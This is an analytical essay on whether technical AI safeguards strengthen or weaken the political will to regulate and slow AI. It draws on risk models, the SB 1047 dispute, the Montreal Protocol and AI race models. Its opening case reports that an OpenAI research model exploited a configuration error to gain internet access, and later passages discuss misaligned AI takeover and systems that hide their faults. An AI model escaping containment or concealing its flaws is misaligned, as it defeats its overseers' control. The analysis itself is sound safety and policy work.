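# Do Technical AI Safeguards Help or Hinder the Political Will to Regulate and Slow AI?

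## What it means for safeguards and political will to be complements or substitutes

Technical research on AI safety aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm by changing how developers train, test and monitor them. AI governance has the same aim but works through laws, standards and international agreements, and some of its proposals would slow the development of more capable systems. Many people who work on one support the other, but they disagree about how the two interact. Some expect technical progress to make regulation easier, because it gives legislators cheap, workable measures to require. Others expect it to make regulation less likely, because people worry less about a problem that engineers seem to have under control.

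Events at OpenAI fit both expectations. The company stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI tightened its security during the pause and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Better safeguards thus ended a slowdown, but technical work also gave outsiders grounds for asking more of the company. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, disclosed that a pilot review had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its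 production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

No government ordered this pause or set the conditions for ending it. Legislators face the same question on a larger scale when they decide whether to require companies to take such measures, or whether to limit how fast they may develop AI.

### Technical work and the will to act on it

A technical safeguard makes AI failure or misuse less likely or less harmful. Examples are alignment training, which shapes what a system tends to do, and software that monitors a system's actions or makes it refuse dangerous requests. An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, used to judge how dangerous it is. Verification is the use of technical means by one party to check that another is keeping to a rule or agreement, for instance that a rival country is not secretly training a large model.

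Evaluations and verification depend on political will much more than safeguards do. A safeguard can protect people even if politicians don't know about it, but an evaluation makes nothing safer until somebody acts on the result, and verification has no use without a rule or agreement to check compliance with.

People mostly use "political will" to explain why a government did nothing. In *Defining Political Will* (2010), Post, Raile and Raile tried to make the term precise enough to measure. They define it as the amount of committed support that a particular solution to a particular problem has among the people able to decide. Their fuller definition requires a sufficient set of decision makers, a shared understanding of a problem on the formal agenda, commitment, and a solution that the decision makers commonly see as potentially effective. "Sufficient" means enough people to pass a policy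 and carry it out, counting those who could block it. The definition also includes capacity, so a sincere coalition without votes or money still has a deficit of political will.

By this standard, the United States had less political will at the end of 2026 than opinion polls suggest. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written just after the midterm elections, Wiblin, an advocate of strong regulation, reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if that slows development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Those figures are closer to a measure of public will, which a toolkit from AcademyHealth, a US health research organisation, defines as a society's shared recognition of a problem and resolve to address it. Political will requires the support of decision makers as well. Wiblin thinks an AI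 bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, and he does not see that many supporting rules strong enough to matter.

National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that the administration has opposed binding AI safety mandates, so a presidential veto is a real obstacle. It also describes Democrats as agreeing that AI needs guardrails but disagreeing about licensing, chartering, liability and taxation, so even those who want to regulate AI don't share a view of the solution.

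Political will is specific to a solution, so a legislator can have it for one AI policy and not for another. Two kinds matter most here. The will to require safeguards is political will for rules that make developers test, secure or monitor their systems. The will to slow development is political will for limits on how fast AI capabilities advance, up to a halt.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills now before Congress, one aimed mainly at regulating AI and the other at slowing it. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June 2026, and it has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would require developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing the safety of their models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar,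 would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The two aims overlap somewhat, since the FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would end once the new agency was in place.

Still, people can want to regulate AI without wanting to slow it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns as long as it does not sacrifice innovation. Someone with that view could accept some required safeguards but would have little interest in a pause. Anyone who claims that technical progress raises or lowers political will therefore needs to say whether they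 mean the will to regulate AI or the will to slow it.

### Two questions in one word

People who call safeguards and political will "complements" may be making either of two claims, the first of which is about value. Two things are complements in value if having more of one makes the other worth more, and substitutes if it makes the other worth less. A two-year pause is worth more if researchers have promising methods to develop during it, so the pause and the methods are complements. If a safeguard already made advanced systems safe, the same pause would add little, and the two would be substitutes.

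The other claim is about the effect on will, which is the change in political will, upward or downward, that a technical advance causes. This effect can point in the opposite direction from the relationship in value. Evaluations and strict rules are complements in value, because an evaluation is worth more in a country where a bad result legally blocks a release. Yet a run of good results might persuade legislators that they do not need the strict rules. Conversely, a cheap monitoring system may prevent less harm where regulation already keeps risk low, which makes the two substitutes in value, but its low price might win over legislators who had feared what regulation would cost.

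A little notation keeps the claims apart. Let s be the amount of safeguards in use, w the amount of political will, and R(s, w) the risk of catastrophe given both. If a change in safeguards also changes will, the total effect of a little more safeguards is

dR/ds = R_s + R_w · w′(s)

The first term, R_s, is the direct effect of additional safeguards on risk, with will held fixed. The second term is their effect through will, which is R_w, the change in risk from a little more will, multiplied by w′(s), the change in will that the additional safeguards cause. We assume that more of either lowers risk, so R_s and R_w are both negative. If w′(s) is positive, safeguards lower risk both directly and by building support for policy. If w′(s) is negative, safeguards lower risk directly but raise it by reducing will. They then do net harm only if the loss of will per unit of safeguards exceeds R_s/R_w,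 the amount of will that would lower risk as much as that unit does directly.

Whether safeguards and will are complements or substitutes in value depends on another quantity, R_sw, which measures how the direct effect of safeguards on risk changes as will grows. When R_sw is negative, safeguards reduce risk more where there is more will, and the two are complements; when it is positive, they are substitutes. The order of differentiation doesn't matter for any smooth R, so if more will makes safeguards more valuable, more safeguards also make will more valuable. R_sw does not by itself determine the sign of w′(s), and much confusion in the dispute comes from arguing for a claim about one and drawing a conclusion about the other.

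Using a single w for political will is a simplification. With two kinds of will, the formula gains a third term, and the two terms for will can have opposite signs. For example, cheap monitoring might increase support for a law that requires monitoring but reduce support for a pause. Whether the net result is good would then depend on how much each policy lowers the risk and how much support for each policy changes.

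What determines w′(s)? The four parts of the definition that Post and colleagues give help to locate the possible routes:

- Commitment depends partly on what a policy costs the people who support it. Technical work can reduce the safety tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building a system safely.
- A shared understanding of the problem can come from evaluations. It can also come from a warning incident, a visible AI failure, short of catastrophe, that could change what the public or governments will support. Good safeguards make such incidents rarer.
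- A solution has to look potentially effective, and evaluations and verification may supply the tests and checks without which a rule would not work.
- Developers' own promises can affect the formal agenda. In a voluntary safety framework, a developer publishes a policy that ties evaluation results to safeguards or limits it promises to apply. Legislators may treat such a policy as a first draft of a law, or as a reason to leave the matter alone.

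Some of these routes raise political will and some lower it, so there is no reason to expect all technical work to affect it in the same direction. A general verdict on "technical safety" would average over kinds of work that have quite different effects.

### What a safeguard is worth at different levels of will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) is the most explicit attempt to tie risk to political will. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Greenblatt distinguishes five situations, from the most political will to the least, and describes what the will in each would make possible. "Handoff" in the table means entrusting AI systems with work that humans would otherwise do, including keeping later systems safe.

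| Plan | Source of support | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | A 10-year period of extensive safety investment, with a slow and controlled rise in AI capability |
| B | The US government | A lead of 1 to 3 years for focused safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Use of a lead of 2 to 9 months for safety work, then a rapid and possibly makeshift handoff |
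| D | A small team inside a company, with minimal institutional support | Limited computing power for reducing risk and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | Very little dedicated effort, so the priority becomes building political will |

He estimates the risk that AI systems take over at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements about events without precedent, so the exact figures deserve little weight. He also uses "political will" more broadly than the political scientists do, to include company leaders' willingness to spend money and time on safety.

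In Plan A, a decade of cooperation is valuable largely because people spend it on safety research. The 68-point gap between 7% and 75% therefore combines the effect of will with the effect of the technical work it allows, so it does not measure R_w with s held fixed. If anything, the estimate implies that will and technical work are complements in value across much of the range, because time without research would presumably help much less.

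Suppose, though, that a new safeguard halves the risk in each of the five situations. It lowers the risk from 75% to 37.5% under Plan E and from 7% to 3.5% under Plan A. Measured in percentage points, the reduction is more than ten times as large under Plan E, where political will is lowest, so safeguards and will look like substitutes in value. As a proportion, the reduction is the same in all five situations, so they look like neither substitutes nor complements.

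Percentage points are the better scale for deciding what to do, because they measure the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The probability of each situation also matters. Cutting risk by 37.5 points in a world with a 2% chance of occurring contributes less than cutting it by 10 points in a world with a 30% chance. Greenblatt considers both probabilities and risk levels and concludes that effort should go mainly into Plans C and D. He stresses the role of the staff and leaders of AI companies.

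Safeguards will rarely cut risk by the same fraction under every plan. A monitoring tool that a handful of engineers can install in a week might help a lot under Plan D and add almost nothing under Plan A, where better protection would already exist. An alignment method that needs two years of testing would be useless under Plan D and perhaps decisive under Plan B. But complementarity in percentage points is hard to achieve when risk differs as much as it does between Plans E and A. A method that removed a twentieth of the 75% risk under Plan E would lower it by 3.75 points. To lower risk by as many points under Plan A, it would have to remove more than half of the 7% risk there.

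### A break-even calculation

This example uses invented numbers to explore how much political will a safeguard would have to destroy before it did net harm. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% if political will is low and 10% if it is high, and there is a 30% chance that it will be high. The total risk is then 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%.

A safeguard that cuts both risks by a tenth, to 36% and 9%, lowers total risk to 27.9% if the chance of high will stays at 30%. If the safeguard also makes legislators complacent, part of this gain disappears. With a chance p of high will, total risk in percentage points is 36 − 27p, which exceeds the original 31 only if p falls below 5/27, or about 18.5%. The safeguard therefore does net harm only if it lowers the chance of high will from 30% to below that level. A safeguard that cuts both risks by a quarter, to 30% and 7.5%, helps even if high will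 becomes impossible, because total risk would then be 30%, still below the original 31%.

| Cut in both risks | Total risk if will does not change | Chance of high will at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.7% | 29.0% |
| 5% | 29.5% | 24.6% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 18.5% |
| 20% | 24.8% | 4.2% |
| 25% | 23.3% | None: it helps even at zero |

If the cut is larger than 22.5%, no loss of will can undo the benefit in this example. For the small cuts near the top of the table, a very small loss is enough. A cut of 1% lowers risk by about 0.3 points, and each one-point fall in the chance of high will raises it by 0.3 points, so a fall of about one point cancels the benefit. Complacency is therefore a much stronger objection to work that reassures people a great deal but protects them very little than to a safeguard that removes a large share of the risk.

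The larger the gap between the low-will and high-will risks, the smaller the loss of will that cancels out a given safeguard's benefit. With Greenblatt's 75% and 7% in place of the invented 40% and 10%, and the same invented 30% chance of high will, total risk starts at 54.6%. A safeguard that cuts both risks by a tenth now breaks even if the chance of high will falls to about 21%. To be beneficial even if that chance falls to zero, a safeguard must cut both risks by roughly 27%. This example exaggerates the effect, however, because Greenblatt's low figure for Plan A already includes the benefits of technical work.

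The two calculations show only how large an effect on the chance of high will would be worth worrying about. Whether a safeguard changes that chance by eleven points, or at all, is a question about politics that arithmetic can't settle.

### When losing the will to slow is the right response

In the break-even example, any loss of political will counts as bad except to the extent that a safeguard makes up for it. This is too severe, because slowing AI development has drawbacks, and the case for accepting them depends on how dangerous development is.

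Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, offers a simple model of this dependence in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). In this model, three factors determine whether a society gets through the development of advanced AI safely. Safety progress is the society's ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is its ability to track and forecast how much risk a given kind of development involves. Capability restraint is its ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it.

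Each developer in the model has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress widens the range, risk evaluation tracks both, and restraint stops the frontier from leaving the range. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight for finding it, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

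Carlsmith's terms only roughly match the ones defined above. Safety progress covers most technical safeguards, and risk evaluation covers evaluations along with forecasts and general scientific understanding. Restraint includes both government enforcement and a single company's caution, and he lists credible ways to verify commitments among the things that make it possible. In the model, the need for restraint depends on the gap between frontier and range, so there is no reason for further restraint once safety progress has removed the hazards ahead and risk evaluation has confirmed that the way is safe.

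In a later essay in the same series, Carlsmith roughly estimates the risks of waiting, since delay prolongs exposure to dangers that safe advanced AI might reduce. He assumes that existential catastrophe from causes other than AI has a probability of about 0.1% a year, and that an individual's risk of death is about 0.75% a year. He argues that even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects a slowdown to achieve that easily for some years, though maybe not for decades. A 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Carlsmith discusses, considers only the interests of people now alive and supports shorter delays, of a few years at most. Both agree that the main variable is how fast risk falls during the delay.

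Suppose we use Carlsmith's lower bar and assume, as another invented figure, that each year of delay removes a tenth of the remaining risk. If the risk is 10%, a year's delay lowers it by one percentage point and is clearly worth it, but if the risk is 0.5%, the same delay lowers it by only 0.05 points and is not worth it. If technical work reduced the risk from 10% to 0.5%, legislators who lost interest in slowing AI would be responding correctly to the facts. Safeguards and slowing are substitutes in value in this example, so a well-informed decision maker would want less slowing as safeguards improve.

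The earlier notation can accommodate this. Let c(w) be the cost of the slowing that will w brings about, in the same units as the risk. A little more safeguards changes the sum of risk and cost by

R_s + (R_w + c′(w)) · w′(s)

The bracket is zero if policy already slows development to the point where the benefit of slightly more slowing would equal its downsides. A small fall in political will then does no net harm, leaving only the safeguard's direct benefit. If policy slows development too much, the bracket is positive and a fall in will is a further gain. Safeguards can do net harm by lowering will only if policy slows development less than the remaining risk justifies, making the bracket negative, and will falls far enough for the resulting harm to outweigh the direct benefit.

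Unwarranted reassurance, meaning a fall in perceived risk that is larger than the fall in actual risk, can bring that about. Suppose a safeguard lowers the actual chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, while legislators who had also believed it was 20% come to believe it is 5%. They will then choose policies suited to a much lower risk than the one they face. Comparing the two falls works best if beliefs were about right to begin with, because for someone who had greatly overestimated the danger, a large fall in perceived risk may correct the error.

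In the OpenAI case, an outsider could not easily tell whether the reassurance was warranted. The company had found and repaired real flaws, which is a reason for perceived risk to fall. How far it should fall depends on whether the repairs work, and independent evaluators had not confirmed that they do. Risk evaluation therefore matters to the dispute beyond supplying tests for regulators, because nobody can tell warranted reassurance from unwarranted without it.

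Even when everyone judges a safeguard correctly, its success can also do harm if it leaves another risk unaddressed. A slowdown gives people more time to deal with many dangers, whereas a safeguard usually deals with one. If refusal training stopped criminals from using AI to build biological weapons, concern about such weapons should fall, and so would support for a slowdown that rested on this concern. But the slowdown might have been the only protection against systems that escape human control. Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, makes a related argument about problems that decision makers cannot see. Risks that they see but that fall on other countries or later generations have the same effect, because decision makers were already doing too little about them and any further loss of will makes matters worse.

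Carlsmith notes that restraint could help with several dangers besides loss of control, including biological catastrophe and AI-powered authoritarianism. He also warns that some forms of restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian states an advantage. More political will to slow development is therefore not always better, even when the risk from misaligned AI remains high. Anyone who argues that a safeguard did harm by reducing that will would have to specify which form of slowing was lost.

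### Pursuing restraint without giving up technical work

Carlsmith supports serious effort toward restraint but rejects the view that people worried about AI should work only on building political will. He does call political will "the first and most central bottleneck" to serious restraint. His basic argument for restraint is that safety research takes time, and that a society that cannot slow down when it has to has no plan if the problem turns out to be hard.

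Carlsmith's argument for continuing technical work depends on how long restraint could last. Governments can monitor large data centres fairly well, but research into more efficient algorithms is much harder to detect. He uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress might slow during a pause, or AI systems that do research might speed it up. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could maintain restraint for at least a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades. If restraint is temporary, its value depends on what people accomplish in the meantime. He mainly wants them to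 make progress on alignment research, much of it with the help of AI, so he is claiming that restraint and technical work are complements in value.

He also thinks a workable regime needs a way to approve further development once it is safe enough, and proposals without one seem to him less likely to be adopted. Approval requires standards, and developers need technical progress to meet them. He pictures something closer to a permit system than a single pause, with requirements that apply again at each new level of capability. Under such a system, a successful safeguard would allow development to proceed without weakening political support for the rule, because legislators would have committed to slowing down when the evidence calls for it, and that commitment would still hold after good results for one generation of models.

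Carlsmith concedes that the political part of this is not obvious. "Just shut it all down" is a simpler demand, and it may be closer to what many members of a coalition for restraint believe. If so, a technical process for approving new systems could reduce political support.

Carlsmith disagrees more deeply with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who favour a global halt. On his account, they think present-day humans are not capable enough to solve alignment and should use the halt to enhance human intelligence first. Others fear that alignment research will itself produce breakthroughs in capability. For anyone confident in either view, R_s is close to zero or even positive, and technical work does little to make up for any loss of political will it causes. Carlsmith replies that such confidence is unjustified, because technical work improves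 humanity's chances in many plausible scenarios, with and without substantial restraint. How much the effect on political will matters therefore depends on a prior judgement about how much technical work can achieve.

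## Cheaper safety and opposition to rules

One argument is that technical work can reduce developers' opposition to safety rules by making compliance cheaper. When a new technique lowers the safety tax, developers have less to lose from a rule that demands safe systems, so they put less effort into opposing it. And if a lobbyist claims that nobody could comply, legislators can point to a developer that already does.

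Suppose a law requires developers to monitor everything their AI agents do, and monitoring adds 10% to the cost of running them (all figures here are invented). A company that spends $2 billion a year on running agents would pay $200 million to comply. If researchers find a way to do the same monitoring for 0.5%, compliance would cost $10 million, and a company that would have hired lobbyists to fight the law may decide not to.

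Any of these steps can fail. A cheaper safety technique lowers the cost of compliance only if the rule requires that technique or an outcome it helps developers reach. Lower costs reduce only the opposition that cost had caused, and a company may also fear lawsuits, delays or stricter rules later. Legislators may doubt a bill for reasons unrelated to whether developers can comply.

### Whether the tax falls as AI speeds up research

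A safeguard that is cheap for today's systems may be expensive for the systems that a law will apply to in three years, especially if AI itself speeds up research in the meantime. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, offer a model that helps with this question. Each developer in it buys computing power and divides it between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s:

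p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

Here p is performance and s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of no disaster. A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to spending on each, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A high θ means a large safety tax, while a θ of zero or less means a small tax or none. A low θ can occur where customers buy only safe products, and Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example.

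They wrote about the price of computing power, but AI systems that do research would act rather like extra computing power for both purposes. If both inputs grow by a factor c, s changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Suppose α = β = 0.5, as in one of their examples, and both inputs quadruple. With θ = 2, the odds of no disaster halve from 9 to 4.5, so the chance of no disaster drops from 90% to about 82%. To keep it at 90%, a developer would have to multiply its safety input by 16 instead of four. With θ = 0.5, the chance of no disaster rises to about 93%.

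So faster research lowers the tax only if safety work gains enough from it. We don't know whether it does in real systems, and Jensen and colleagues note that far less research exists on how safety scales with computing power than on how performance does. The calculation also assumes that AI speeds up safety and performance research equally. If AI systems were much better at making training efficient than at finding hidden flaws, the tax could rise even with a low θ.

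### What opponents of SB 1047 objected to

California's SB 1047 is a good place to look for the argument that a rule requires something nobody knows how to do. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of large AI models, and the companies providing the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

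Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the argument most directly. In a letter to Wiener of 7 August 2024, posted by the House Science Committee Democrats, she wrote that the science of AI safety "is still in its infancy" and that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations the bill relied on were "significantly underdeveloped". According to CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, she also objected that firms would have to follow guidance from industry and the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that did not yet exist. Two days after her letter, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) joined the opposition, citing a "lack of developed technical standards and guidance".

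Supporters disputed the facts. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to House Democrats who made the same complaint, argues that the bill did not require developers to follow NIST's guidance, and that NIST had in any case published detailed recommendations in July 2024. But supporters agreed that a mandate needs technical work behind it. When Wiener announced the bill, his office said it would help write into law the best practices of a new NIST-led consortium on measuring and evaluating AI.

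Lofgren complained that nobody yet knew which tests to require. Cheaper tests would not have resolved that complaint, but better ones might have, since she said she firmly supported AI governance against demonstrable risks.

Other objections had little or nothing to do with technique. Lofgren thought the bill focused too much on hypothetical existential risks, and in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) she added that the federal government should handle the issue. OpenAI (2024) also supported federal regulation in its letter opposing the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted that the bill would harm innovation, investment and American leadership in technology. This last objection may be partly about compliance costs, since costs are one reason investors stay away.

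In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Wiener said that the bill asked AI companies to formalise safety evaluations they had already publicly committed to. If so, the tests themselves would have added little to their costs, yet some of the companies fought the bill. This counts against the argument that cheaper safety reduces opposition to rules. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill the "bare minimum" and noted that it had no licensing regime. Perhaps companies objected less to testing than to losing the freedom to stop testing.

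The governor had different reasons. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, criticised the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous or more so. He feared that this would give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting or uses sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted any rule to rest on empirical evidence about AI systems and what they can do.

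A cheaper safeguard would not have answered these objections, but a reliable way to measure how dangerous a model is might have, because legislators could have used that measure instead of size and cost. Technical immaturity was part of the case against SB 1047, so progress would have taken an argument away from the bill's opponents, though it is hard to know whether any of them would have changed sides. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, avoided some of the problem by starting from commitments that developers had already made.

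### CFC substitutes and the Montreal Protocol

The regulation of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is a case from environmental policy that can be studied from start to finish. CFCs were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams until governments restricted them to protect the ozone layer. According to a popular account, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 succeeded because substitutes were readily available, which would mean that technology made the policy possible.

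In 1974, two scientists proposed that CFCs destroy ozone, and DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, soon started looking for substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont's scientists had identified several by the late 1970s, but that all of them were too toxic or too costly. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, when manufacturers could simply switch to alternatives such as pump sprays. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to restrict other uses, and DuPont helped to organise a trade association against the plan. The association faced little public pressure, because interest had waned once CFCs were gone from spray cans. A cheap fix for the most familiar use seems to have weakened the will to deal with the rest.

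Around 1981, manufacturers stopped researching substitutes for CFCs. They expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much and saw little sign of regulation. In 1985, British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. DuPont announced its support for international limits on CFCs in September 1986, before anyone had a commercial replacement for most uses. It said that it had published its findings on alternatives in 1980, but that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentive to develop them. It thought companies could introduce them in volume in about five years with the right incentives.

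Governments signed the protocol a year later. It froze CFC production at 1986 levels from 1990 and aimed to halve CFC use by the end of the century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. DuPont promised in March 1988 to stop making CFCs, after a scientific panel had found ozone loss over the northern hemisphere as well. Later that year it said it would begin commercial production of a substitute for car air conditioners and refrigerators in 1990, according to the newspaper's *Du Pont Taking Steps to Protect Endangered Ozone*. By January 1990 the company had spent more than $100 million on research into substitutes and expected to spend up to $1 billion on the transition, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). In June 1990, governments agreed in London to end production by 2000.

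*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) concludes from patents and scientific articles that the treaty caused much of the innovation. The 2021 working paper compares 14 candidate substitutes with industrial chemicals with similar uses but no connection to ozone. Before 1987, few patents or articles mentioned the substitutes, and the numbers were steady. Afterwards, patents rose by about 400% and articles by about 500% relative to the comparison group. A second statistical method gives smaller increases of about 135% and 180%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

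Patents on substitutes rose gradually after the treaty was signed, which looks more like new research than the release of existing inventions. Dugoua argues that they would have jumped immediately if companies had kept finished substitutes secret until a treaty made them worth patenting.

Chemists knew which molecules to try well before the treaty, and Maxwell and Briscoe think this made the switch feasible. The industry's admission that it could develop substitutes within five years strengthened the case for a complete phase-out. But the expensive work of testing, manufacturing and adapting equipment came after governments had committed. The results of that work then helped governments agree on stricter limits. Advocates of AI regulation could conclude that a modest but binding rule is worth having even while safeguards are expensive, because it gives companies a reason to make them cheaper.

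Cheaper safety does not explain DuPont's change of mind, however, because the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. Ordinary CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, and a worldwide limit would create a market for specialised chemicals that few competitors could make. Customers could afford the higher price because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. Maxwell and Briscoe use "the green and the greedy" to describe coalitions between environmentalists and companies that would profit from regulation. An AI developer well ahead of its rivals in safety might also support regulation to gain an advantage over them, even if complying were expensive.

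### Spending a safety gain on speed

Developers can use a safety advance to build the same system more safely, or to build a more powerful system at the old level of risk. Economists call the second response risk compensation. For example, some drivers go faster because they are wearing seatbelts. Seatbelts usually still save lives on balance, but competition makes the problem worse for AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which firms cut safety to improve their chances of winning a race, which pushes their competitors to do the same.

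*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive version of a model that deals directly with safety advances. The model includes a curve showing the highest performance a firm can reach at each level of safety, and a breakthrough raises that curve. Firms can then keep their old performance and be safer, or accept a riskier design to outperform their rivals. Modeling Cooperation, which helped build the app, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that the second response can cancel the whole benefit, even if every company knows about the breakthrough.

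A smaller example, with invented functions, shows how. Two firms compete for a prize worth 1. Each chooses a performance level p, and its chance of winning is its share of their combined performance, as in the model by Jensen and colleagues. If a firm wins, its system causes a disaster with probability p/k, where k is the quality of the safety techniques available to both, and a disaster destroys the prize. The first firm's expected payoff is

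p₁/(p₁ + p₂) · (1 − p₁/k)

Higher performance makes a firm more likely to win, but also makes the prize more likely to be destroyed. If each firm responds as well as it can to the other, both choose performance p = k/3, and the risk of disaster is one third. If a breakthrough doubles k, both firms double their performance, and the risk stays at one third. The risk would be lower if a disaster harmed the firms beyond the loss of the prize, but raising k would still not change it.

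Everything depends on whether firms can and may raise their performance. The table shows what happens when k rises from 1 to 2.

| Limit on the firms | Performance before and after | Risk before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33, then 0.67 | 33%, then 33% |
| Performance cannot exceed 0.2 | 0.2, then 0.2 | 20%, then 10% |
| Law caps the risk at 10% | 0.1, then 0.2 | 10%, then 10% |

The second row corresponds to what Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary, a level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Firms that care little about safety may already be at this boundary, in which case a safety advance always reduces risk. Firms that care somewhat about safety stay below it, so they can respond to a safety advance by speeding up, and a small advance may not make anyone safer. Only an advance large enough to bring them to the boundary is sure to help. Oddly,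 this implies that safety research does the most good among reckless developers, provided they adopt it.

A law that limited performance would work like the boundary. Safety advances would reduce risk, so slowing and safeguards are complements in value here. Under the 10% cap, however, developers use the whole advance to increase performance. Society gets more capable systems at the risk it had already accepted, and only a stricter cap would make it safer.

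Complete cancellation requires rather special conditions. If additional performance is expensive, firms will take part of the gain as safety even without a boundary. Modeling Cooperation also mentions a version in which a safety advance increases total risk, but considers it highly unlikely in practice. However, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that, in most of the cases it modelled, racing gets more dangerous when a small lead counts for more. In the small example, if the chance of winning depends on the square of performance, the risk rises from a third to a half.

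In a 2026 model summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh studied whether firms race at all. Two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster. They can keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. A safeguard that made disaster less likely might therefore lead firms that had held back out of fear to start racing, even with no government involved.

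There is little evidence about what real developers do with safety gains. OpenAI resumed training in October 2026 after improving its security. Risk compensation would predict this, but a developer following a sensible safety policy would do the same, so the episode is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

### When only cautious developers adopt safeguards

The race models above assume that everyone benefits from a safety advance. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the opposite assumption. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The post rests on four premises:

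1. Labs with more capable AI improve it faster than labs with less capable AI.
2. Cautious labs, which hold themselves to higher safety standards, develop capabilities more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless labs are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious labs will adopt more of the standards that outside safety research recommends than reckless labs will.

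The author compares three scenarios. In the first, which the author considers the present situation, safety research is strong and policy is weak. Researchers keep showing that more safeguards are necessary, but only cautious labs adopt them. Those labs eventually fall far behind reckless ones as investment and AI-assisted research widen the gap. In the second, research and policy are both weak, so cautious labs do only slightly more checking than the others and still have a chance of leading. In the third, both are strong. The government enforces the same standards on everyone, and labs that fail the checks have to slow down. The author ranks the first scenario as the worst and proposes spending more on lobbying and policy, ideally without cutting research.

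The author thinks the second premise is perhaps the weakest. Safety takes computing power, and a failed check can mean retraining a model. Caution can also lose a company contracts. The author's example is the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which prevents federal contractors from using its products. An earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), also assumes this premise. Its safe developers spend more and move more slowly, but its unsafe developers may suffer a disaster and lose what they have gained. A developer that moves one and a half times as fast as a safe one but has a 40% chance of losing everything makes 0.9 times as much progress on average. OpenAI's 11-day pause was a small setback of this kind, since it followed a failure of containment. The author answers that dangerous systems may hide their faults until it is too late, in which case recklessness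 would not slow a lab down before then.

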